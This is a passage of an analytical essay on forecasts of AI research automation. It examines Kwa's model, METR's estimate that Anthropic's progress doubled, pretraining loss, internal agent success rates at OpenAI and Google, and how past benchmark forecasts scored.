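Six months earlier, Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, had proposed giving up horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33. Kwa thought horizons were too poorly defined to determine the growth factor, and that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range more.

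His model predicts f, the share of AI research and development that AI can automate:

f = σ(v(log E − log E½))

Here E is effective compute, E½ is the level at which AI can automate half of the work, and v sets how quickly the automated fraction, f, rises with E. People do whatever AI can't, and their work is the bottleneck, so the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). Automating half of the work doubles the speed of research, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Faster research then makes E grow faster.

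Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa assumed that capability does not grow faster than exponentially unless its inputs do, that AI never automates quite everything, and that progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another. These three assumptions push the date later. Kwa also assumed that enough computing power can make up for any shortage of labour, which pushes it earlier.

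Errors in METR's task lengths do not affect this result directly, but Kwa calls most of the inputs educated guesses. He put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. He also notes that past data are of little use for testing the model, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

Kwa's model and the group's simple uplift model share the same basic curve. If uplift is 1/(1 − f), then uplift minus 1 equals f/(1 − f), the odds that correspond to f. In Kwa's formula, these odds grow exponentially whenever effective compute does. At the rates he assumed for January 2026, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, with fivefold coming from better software and 2.6-fold from more hardware. The table holds that rate constant and starts with f at 37.5%.

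| 1/v | Uplift minus 1 doubles every | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.9 months | around the start of 2029 |
| 3 | 9.7 months | around the start of 2032 |
| 4.2 | 13.6 months | spring 2034 |

Kwa considered values of 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2, so Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is at the fast end of Kwa's range. This explains much of the difference between their dates, and their different milestones explain some of it. Kokotajlo's target of 20 corresponds to 95% automation, which Kwa's curve reaches about two years before it reaches 99% if 1/v is 3. Kokotajlo's estimate also covers only coding, while Kwa's covers all AI research and development.

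Repeated measurements could show which doubling time is right. METR suggests running uplift studies at intervals, or giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones. If uplift was 2 in August 2026, it will be 6.3 in August 2027 at a five-month doubling time and 3.4 at 9.7 months. Even crude studies could distinguish between these values if their bias stayed about the same. By then, however, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder would be only three months away.

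## METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic and the forecasts for 2027

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, the AI Futures Project used this estimate to revise its forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher, its milestone for the full automation of AI research. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now the whole group thought it would probably happen in 2027. Most of the evidence that METR could publish came from a composite capability index, so errors in the index affect the new forecasts.

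### What METR measured

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the work, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment. As Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's scores.

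The index is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it uses the same kind of fit. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a dataset of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, which Anthropic combines with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores link the two sets, so AECI and ECI values can't be compared directly. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that most of the tests have a clear goal and a checkable result. The AECI is therefore skewed toward gradable tasks, as the ECI is.

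METR fitted one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and another to those after it. The index rose by about 15 points a year on the earlier line and 29 on the later one, a ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier line starts in March 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024. The near doubling METR found is therefore measured against a pace that had already nearly doubled.

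The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. METR allowed for more uncertainty in its overall judgement. Most of the team thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but said they would not be surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### Why the ratio could be 1.1 or 2.9

An index like this needs an assumption about how the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks is distributed. Suppose a model solves every task whose difficulty is below its capability and fails the rest. Its score is then the share of tasks below that level, and how the score rises with capability depends on how many easy, medium and hard tasks there are.

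Suppose a company's best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 90% in one year and from 90% to 99% in the next. The table shows the gain in capability under three assumptions, with each scale set so that the first year's gain is 22 points.

| Assumed distribution of task difficulty | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the ECI's formula | 22 points | 24 points |
| Normal | 22 points | 18 points |
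| Even, up to a fixed maximum | 22 points | 5 points |

The same scores imply slightly faster progress under the first assumption and slower progress under the other two. A logistic distribution has more very hard tasks than a normal one, so a model has to gain more capability to solve the last few. Other benchmarks narrow the range of possible estimates, but few hard benchmarks have been run on both the newest models and older ones.

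When METR tried other assumptions about difficulty, the AECI's growth rate since October 2025 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The scores therefore do not show whether the rate of progress has hardly changed or almost tripled.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations. The index may have underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the measured acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 could be too low for Anthropic.

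Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later rise. A small error at the point where the lines meet affects both slopes. If the index placed Anthropic's models three points too low in October 2025, the earlier rate should be about 17 points a year instead of 15, and the later one 26 instead of 29. The later rate would then be 1.5 times the earlier one.

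The same ratio also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, an assumption about task difficulty could determine whether the estimate reaches two.

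### The redacted evidence and the 80% guess

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. The public version includes the AECI scores of unreleased models but leaves out METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, data on important research inputs, and the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration.

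METR considered several possible causes of the faster progress, including computing power, hiring, data, better algorithms and AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but Anthropic removed the evidence for this too. Researchers told METR that they used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try many more. One researcher gave AI agents ten ideas at a time.

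METR thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Its "guess" was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. According to the forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

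Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, calculated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster than before, they have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

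√(labour × experimental compute)

With experimental compute growing on its old trend, labour therefore has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest ideas are already used up. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

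In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that researchers are anywhere near that much faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would accelerate overall progress by only 10 to 12%. This understates AI's full effect because the comparison is with GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers considerably.

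Tadepalli also notes that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Multiplying this by Tadepalli's 1.10 to 1.12 gives about 1.4, which matches METR's ratio for all developers but leaves much of the 1.9 unexplained.

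### From a ratio to a date

The AI Futures Project wanted to know how much of the faster progress was due to AI. If progress is r times as fast as before and AI causes a share s of the increase, the acceleration due to AI is

1 + s × (r − 1)

With r at 1.9 and s at 80%, this gives 1.72. Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7. In their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of an acceleration at least that large by November was under 4%. When they reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in their model, the acceleration did not reach 1.7 until about April 2027, five months later.

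They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Depends on a capability index? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 | Yes, through METR's estimate |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | Yes |
| Growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Yes |
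| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | during 2027 | Probably |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 | No |
| Growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 | No |

Research taste is the ability to choose research directions, design experiments and interpret results. Its two dates depend on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the model's settings. For uplift per index point, the date is December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI had automated almost nothing a year earlier. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but applies only if AI research can keep accelerating without more computing power.

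The two methods that don't use an index give later dates than most of the others. Both use Anthropic's data about itself, and people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, which would make the mid-2028 date too early. But neither method accounts for AI further speeding up its own development, which would make both dates too late.

The February date is the most sensitive to METR's estimate. The forecasters ran their model with many combinations of settings and kept the runs in which AI had accelerated progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. This treats 1.7 as correct, even though their August forecast had made it very unlikely. Raising the probability of a large acceleration from 4% to 50% requires evidence that is 24 times as likely under a large acceleration as under a smaller one. The AECI alone is much weaker evidence than that if ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 fit almost equally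 well. METR's judgement from the redacted evidence could make up the difference, but outsiders can't check it. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May.

The next table uses the simpler extrapolation of research taste to show how a different ratio would affect the forecast. It counts from September 2026 and changes only the speed of progress.

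| Index growth compared with before | Acceleration due to AI, at 80% | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | February to June 2028 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | November 2027 to January 2028 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | July to September 2027 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | April to May 2027 |

The assumption about task difficulty therefore moves this forecast by about a year. The true effect could be larger, because another assumption would also change how far today's models are from the milestone. At a ratio of 1.1, the acceleration due to AI would be smaller than the 1.2 that the group assumed for May, and there would be little reason to abandon the August forecasts. At 2.9, the filtered model would presumably give a date earlier than February 2027.

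METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, while research taste is hard to grade. If research taste were still improving at the rate from before October 2025, the same extrapolation would give April to August 2028. The forecast would then be almost a year too early, even if METR's ratio of 1.9 were exactly right.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not always as far. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner but is unsure whether progress will then keep accelerating, partly because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

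### One jump or a steeper trend

Anthropic introduced a new class of larger models with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A single jump at that point could make a fitted straight line steeper even if the rate of progress was the same before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone who saw only the public models could have defended this explanation. The unreleased models that METR added showed further improvement after the jump and raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

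dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump combined with a change of slope also fits well. The slope after the jump was then 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change came ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview. dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

Suppose that a milestone lies 29 points above the newest model, and that the rate before the jump was 15 points a year.

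| Reading of the AECI chart | Rate from now on | Wait for the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper trend without a jump | 29 points a year | 12 months |
| Jump and steeper trend | 24 points a year | 14 months |
| Jump only | 15 points a year | 23 months |

A forecaster who mistakes a jump for a steeper trend would predict a date 11 months too early, but a jump combined with a steeper trend makes little difference to the forecast. If Anthropic introduces another class of models within the year, producing another jump, the wait will be shorter than the last two rows show.

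The unreleased models are the main evidence against a single jump, but some of them may not be independent data points. Two have the same dates as public models, and their scores differ from those models' scores by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of one model. If so, the second version in each pair adds little information about the trend.

Choosing different models also changes the slope. dprkay's line for only the recent Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the line for the Mythos models. If both lines continued, the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. The Opus models may have been catching up by learning from the Mythos models' outputs, in which case they can't keep improving at the same rate once they have caught up.

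### Pretraining loss as a check

Faster progress should also be visible in a measure that needs no benchmark. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of N pieces,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. The text itself contains the right answers, so there is no answer key to get wrong and no human time to estimate.

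In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Graders cannot have caused this change, so it supports the view that AI progress sped up in 2026, though it happened at a different company and a few months later than the speedup METR estimated at Anthropic. The faster period covers only about nine months, and because the sample is all code, it does not show whether models also became better at predicting other text.

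Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists the figures he compared with the AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
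|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher on the index. At 15 points a year, that is nearly a year and a half of progress that the loss does not show. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140. A forecaster who relied on loss in 2024 and 2025 would have missed most of the gains from reasoning and predicted too late a date.

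Relying on loss now could cause the opposite error. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index is 10 points higher. If every fall in loss of that size corresponded to a 10-point rise in the index, the trend before February 2026 would equal about 8 points a year and the recent trend 56. The recent rate would be almost twice as fast as the AECI has risen, even since October 2025. One pair of models is a poor basis for this conversion, but there is no agreed way to convert loss into a forecast date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

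Loss also has a lower limit, because no model can predict text perfectly. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where this limit is, so a forecaster who extends the curve has much the same problem as one who must guess a benchmark's score ceiling. Each company measures loss on its own code, so forecasters can compare the slopes between companies but not the values.

Developers can also change the loss without changing what a model can do. Kaplan mentions the training set-up and the format of the test as factors. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z" and so would predict ordinary text badly. This matters most if companies agree to limits on loss, as Pachocki proposed, because they would then have a reason to inflate their models' losses. Forecasters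 who used those figures would underestimate the models and predict dates that are too late.

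## Time horizons measured on real work at OpenAI and Google

Benchmarks and pretraining loss measure AI on material that evaluators have chosen. A company can also record how often AI agents complete the work its employees give them. OpenAI published such figures for its researchers in autumn 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

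| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates have risen quickly, but they are much lower than one would expect from METR's results. Faisal reports a 50% horizon of one working week (40 hours) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For a model with that horizon and a typical slope of 0.86, METR's formula predicts about 91% success on tasks in the first row and 84% on tasks in the second.

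### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), used data from sessions in which members of the research organisation worked with coding agents. Some of these members build infrastructure or manage projects, so not all of the tasks are research in the narrow sense. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated, not measured, human completion times. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The newer figures come from a November report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), which presumably used much the same method.

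Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes partly reintroduces the bias toward gradable tasks found in benchmarks. If a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks had no clear outcome, the true success rate in October could be anywhere from 37%, if all of those tasks failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded. Failure seems more likely on tasks whose results are hard to establish, so 46% may be too high.

The rule about interventions has the opposite effect. METR writes out its instructions in full before an agent starts, but a researcher may forget to mention something and add it an hour later. A task completed this way doesn't count towards the 46%. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, counting tasks with interventions would raise the success rate at this length from the published 35%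 to over 70%.

The difference affects how to interpret OpenAI's announcement that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A forecaster who took this to mean a 50% horizon of three working days without help would start from 24 hours, but the success rates in the table imply a little over two hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, this mistake would make the forecast 14 months too early.

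Google's findings are similar. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research and development, but that people remain involved and the process as a whole has not sped up significantly. Google's figures imply a time horizon of about nine minutes at 80% success, according to the ratios Ramez Naam calculated in November.

### Naam's calculation

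Naam compared the companies' records with the time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks. At 80% success, the horizon inferred from the ECI scores of the companies' own models was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's.

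Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller ratios use the same internal figures, the ECI scores of the companies' own models implied horizons of 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

OpenAI's published success rates give nearly the same internal figure. If the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours on average, doubling task length reduces the odds of success from 0.85 to 0.54. In METR's formula, that means a slope β of 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

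The step from the ECI to a horizon is less certain. With GPT-5 as the starting point (an ECI of 150 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes) and Epoch AI's rough figure of five points per doubling, the approximate conversion is

80% horizon = 25 minutes × 2^((ECI − 150)/5)

A horizon of 6.6 hours then corresponds to an ECI of 170, and 26.7 hours to an ECI of 180. But at 14 points a year, the index would have reached only about 165 by 1 September. Naam's larger figure therefore depends on a steeper conversion, a model far above the trend, or both. It also fits poorly with METR's measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February, so horizons would have had to double every month and a half to reach 26.7 hours by September.

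One objection Naam discusses is that the ECI might not be the best measure. The table uses other ways to estimate the 80% horizon on benchmark tasks and compares each result with OpenAI's 12 minutes.

| Estimate for autumn 2026 | 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's figure | Forecast later by, at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI trend with the conversion above | 3.3 hours | 17 | 16 months |
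| Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, doubled every four months | 3.8 hours | 19 | 17 months |
| Naam, for OpenAI's own models | 6.6 hours | 33 | 20 months |
| One fifth of METR's 40 hours at 50% success | 8 hours | 40 | 21 months |
| Naam, for the best model | 26.7 hours | 133 | 28 months |

The second and fourth rows don't use the ECI, and the fourth gives a larger gap than Naam's 33, so the choice of measure matters less than the objection suggests. The first four rows are within five months of each other, and the fifth is the outlier.

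### Whether the gap is widening

A constant ratio of 33 delays every milestone by the same 20 months. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If so, the delay is longer for more distant milestones. The next table shows how long the 80% horizon would take to grow from 12 minutes to a work-month of 167 hours. A forecast that starts from 6.6 hours and assumes a four-month doubling time reaches a work-month in 19 months.

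| Doubling time on real work | Wait for a one-month horizon | Later than the benchmark forecast by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 39 months | 20 months |
| 5 months | 49 months | 30 months |
| 7 months | 68 months | 49 months |
| 19 months | 15 years | 14 years |

OpenAI's success rates support either the second row or the last, depending on the success threshold. Applying METR's formula to the March rates gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had grown to 2 hours 13 minutes, a doubling time of five months, but the 80% horizon had grown only to 16 minutes, a doubling time of 19 months.

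As a rough comparison, METR estimated in March that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and its November results were about 40 hours for recent models. The table is based on the assumption that 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

| | March | October or November |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
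| Ratio at 50% | 19 | 18 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 3.2 hours | 8 hours |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Ratio at 80% | 15 | 29 |

The gap is large at 50% success but has hardly changed, while at 80% it has almost doubled. The comparison is crude, because METR changed its tasks in between and the March figure is for another company's model, but it suggests that how much the gap has widened depends on the success threshold.

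The 80% horizon barely moved because agents improved most on the longer tasks. Their success rate nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours but only doubled on tasks of two to four hours. This flattened the fitted curve, which shortens the 80% horizon. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would have given an 80% horizon of 36 minutes instead of 16. Its doubling time would then have been under five months, and most of the widening would have disappeared.

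An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is also an extrapolation from tasks that take at least two hours. OpenAI tracks several ranges of task length, and success rates on short tasks are better evidence of the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. If agents still fail a fifth of 15-minute tasks, and failed about the same share in March, Naam is right that reliability has stalled. That would matter for work in which mistakes are serious or hard to notice, but less for work that a researcher can quickly check and have an agent redo.

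OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the five-month doubling time holds, agents will by then complete half of the delegated tasks that take a person about 23 hours, or three working days. OpenAI hasn't said what horizon an automated researcher would need, but three days is short for a research project.

### Anthropic's position

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, which would make figures from OpenAI and Google weak evidence about the frontier. This has some force against the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare work done by one company's models with the best model from any company. The ratios of 33 and 41 instead use the ECI scores of the companies' own models. Going from 33 to 133 takes two doublings, so about eight of the 28 months in the earlier table reflect a difference between models rather than between benchmarks and real work.

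Even if Anthropic's models are eight months ahead, they may do much worse on delegated work than on benchmarks, as OpenAI's do. Anthropic hasn't published figures that would show whether they do. Naam criticises the company for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI and for redacting the strongest evidence in METR's assessment.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so we can't use them to judge which company's agents are better. If agents succeeded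 at every task they received but researchers delegated only a tenth of the work, OpenAI's measure would be 100% and Anthropic's at most 10%.

### Impossible tasks

Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist or getting an experiment to work when the idea behind it is wrong. These impossible tasks cap the achievable score, just as faulty tests do on a benchmark, and Naam lists them as a third objection. METR's timed tasks avoid this problem because at least one person has completed each of them.

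If a share q of the tasks at every length is impossible, the measured success rate is (1 − q) times the rate on the possible tasks. The table below shows the horizons that result from dividing OpenAI's October rates by (1 − q) and refitting METR's formula. The last two columns show Naam's ratio of 33 reduced in proportion.

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon on possible tasks | Ratio to the benchmark horizon | Forecast later by, at a four-month doubling time |
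|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 minutes | 33 | 20 months |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 21 | 18 months |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 12 | 15 months |

If more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% time horizon on the raw data. METR's results predict 84% success on four-to-eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents achieved 35%. Impossible tasks explain only part of this gap, since more than half of the tasks of that length would have to be impossible to explain all of it.

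OpenAI could estimate the share by giving a random sample of failed tasks to its own researchers. Their success rate would also show how often a skilled person can complete the same tasks from the same instructions without asking a question, which is not yet known.

### Which tasks researchers delegate

A benchmark's tasks stay the same from one model to the next, but researchers choose what to give their agents, and OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. Grouping tasks by length corrects for the increase in length but not for the shift to higher-level work, because a three-hour task can be much harder when it is described vaguely than when it is described precisely.

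An invented example shows how much progress a shift toward vaguer tasks can hide. Suppose that, on tasks of two to four hours, agents' success rate rises from 30% to 60% when the task is precisely described and from 5% to 30% when it is vague. Suppose also that the share of precise tasks falls from 80% to 40% as researchers become more ambitious. The overall success rate then rises from 25% to 42%, but it would have reached 54% if researchers had kept delegating the same mix. At a constant slope, a measured doubling time of five months would correspond to a true one of about three, and AI would be improving faster on real work than on METR's tasks.

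The mix of tasks can also become easier as researchers learn what agents are good at. The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%. Success rates differ enough between kinds of work for this to matter. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If these tasks were equally long, the difference in success would correspond to a factor of about 39 in task length at OpenAI's slope of 0.66, which is as large as the whole gap between benchmarks and real work.

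OpenAI classified its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring runs had grown considerably, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. Suppose agents succeeded at most run checks but only 25% of other tasks. If run checks rose from 10% to 30% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 41% without any improvement in the models.

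Changes in the mix of tasks make a forecast too late if researchers mainly start giving agents harder tasks, and too early if they mainly get better at choosing tasks that agents can do. OpenAI's figures don't show which effect is larger. Running an older model on a sample of October's tasks would separate improvements in the models from changes in the mix, as METR has suggested for measuring uplift.

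### Errors in the classifier

OpenAI writes that success rates on researchers' tasks could be more useful than simple counts of code, but are "complex to develop and validate". A classifier used to grade sessions may count flawed work as a success because the report of it is convincing, or count a correct result as a failure because the researcher moved on without comment.

If OpenAI's classifier mislabels one in ten successes and one in ten failures, a true success rate of 45% will be measured as 46%, but a true rate of 87.5% will be measured as 80%. Correcting both October rates for such errors leaves the 50% horizon almost unchanged at 2 hours 14 minutes but raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. Errors in the estimated human times would also flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon, as they do in METR's data. Google's similar figure is evidence against a fault specific to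 OpenAI's classifier, but not against an error that both companies' methods share.

These errors all affect the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon, so the 50% horizon is a safer basis for a correction. METR's 40 hours is 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, which is equivalent to 17 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

### Forecasts that already allow for the gap

How much of this delay to add to a forecast depends on what the forecast already assumes. Naam also compares the companies' figures with the original *AI 2027* scenario and finds ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. But the horizons in that scenario are for tasks like METR's, and Lifland had already required a horizon 20 times as long on those tasks as on real projects. Replacing his factor of 20 with 33 adds 0.7 doublings, or about three months at a four-month doubling time.

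Kwa and colleagues' forecast of a one-month horizon in late 2029 includes no such allowance. To use it as the date when AI will do a month of ordinary research work, a reader has to add the full correction. For a factor of 33, that is 35 months at the seven-month doubling time they used.

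## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

Forecasters have predicted benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue for 2025 and 2026, and these predictions can be checked, unlike forecasts of milestones that haven't arrived. Four analyses published in 2026 scored such predictions. Three found that most were too low, meaning that progress came earlier than forecast. The fourth found that progress was slower than a well-known scenario had predicted.

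### Benchmark scores at the end of 2025

Epoch AI reviewed the AI Digest survey's one-year forecasts for five benchmarks. The last column of the table shows each forecast's error as a length of time. For the four forecasts that were too low, this time is estimated by assuming that percentage scores followed a logistic curve between the year's first and last scores, and that RE-Bench scores rose in a straight line. For SWE-bench Verified, it is based on the actual date in April 2026 when a model first passed the forecast of 88%.

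| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 6 months late |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months late |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | under a month late |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | under a month late |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | about 3 months early |

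On average, the five forecasts were just over a month late. If SWE-bench Verified scores had kept rising at their 2025 pace, they would not have reached 88% until January 2027, and the average forecast would have been about half a month early. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it.

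Measurement had little to do with the large miss on Cybench. Judging from the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI thinks that some didn't extrapolate and just expected the hacking tasks to be hard. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores, because high scores would draw attention to how dangerous their models were.

Some of the scores are hard to compare over time. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the first and last scores come from largely different tests. The starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own evaluation of o3, while the highest score Epoch AI measured for the same model was 18.7%. With 18.7% as the starting score, the log-odds of success rose by 1.09 over the year instead of 0.78, which makes progress about 40% faster.

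Cotra came third in the survey but, in a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reported overestimating scores on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% about a week after Cotra submitted the forecast.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

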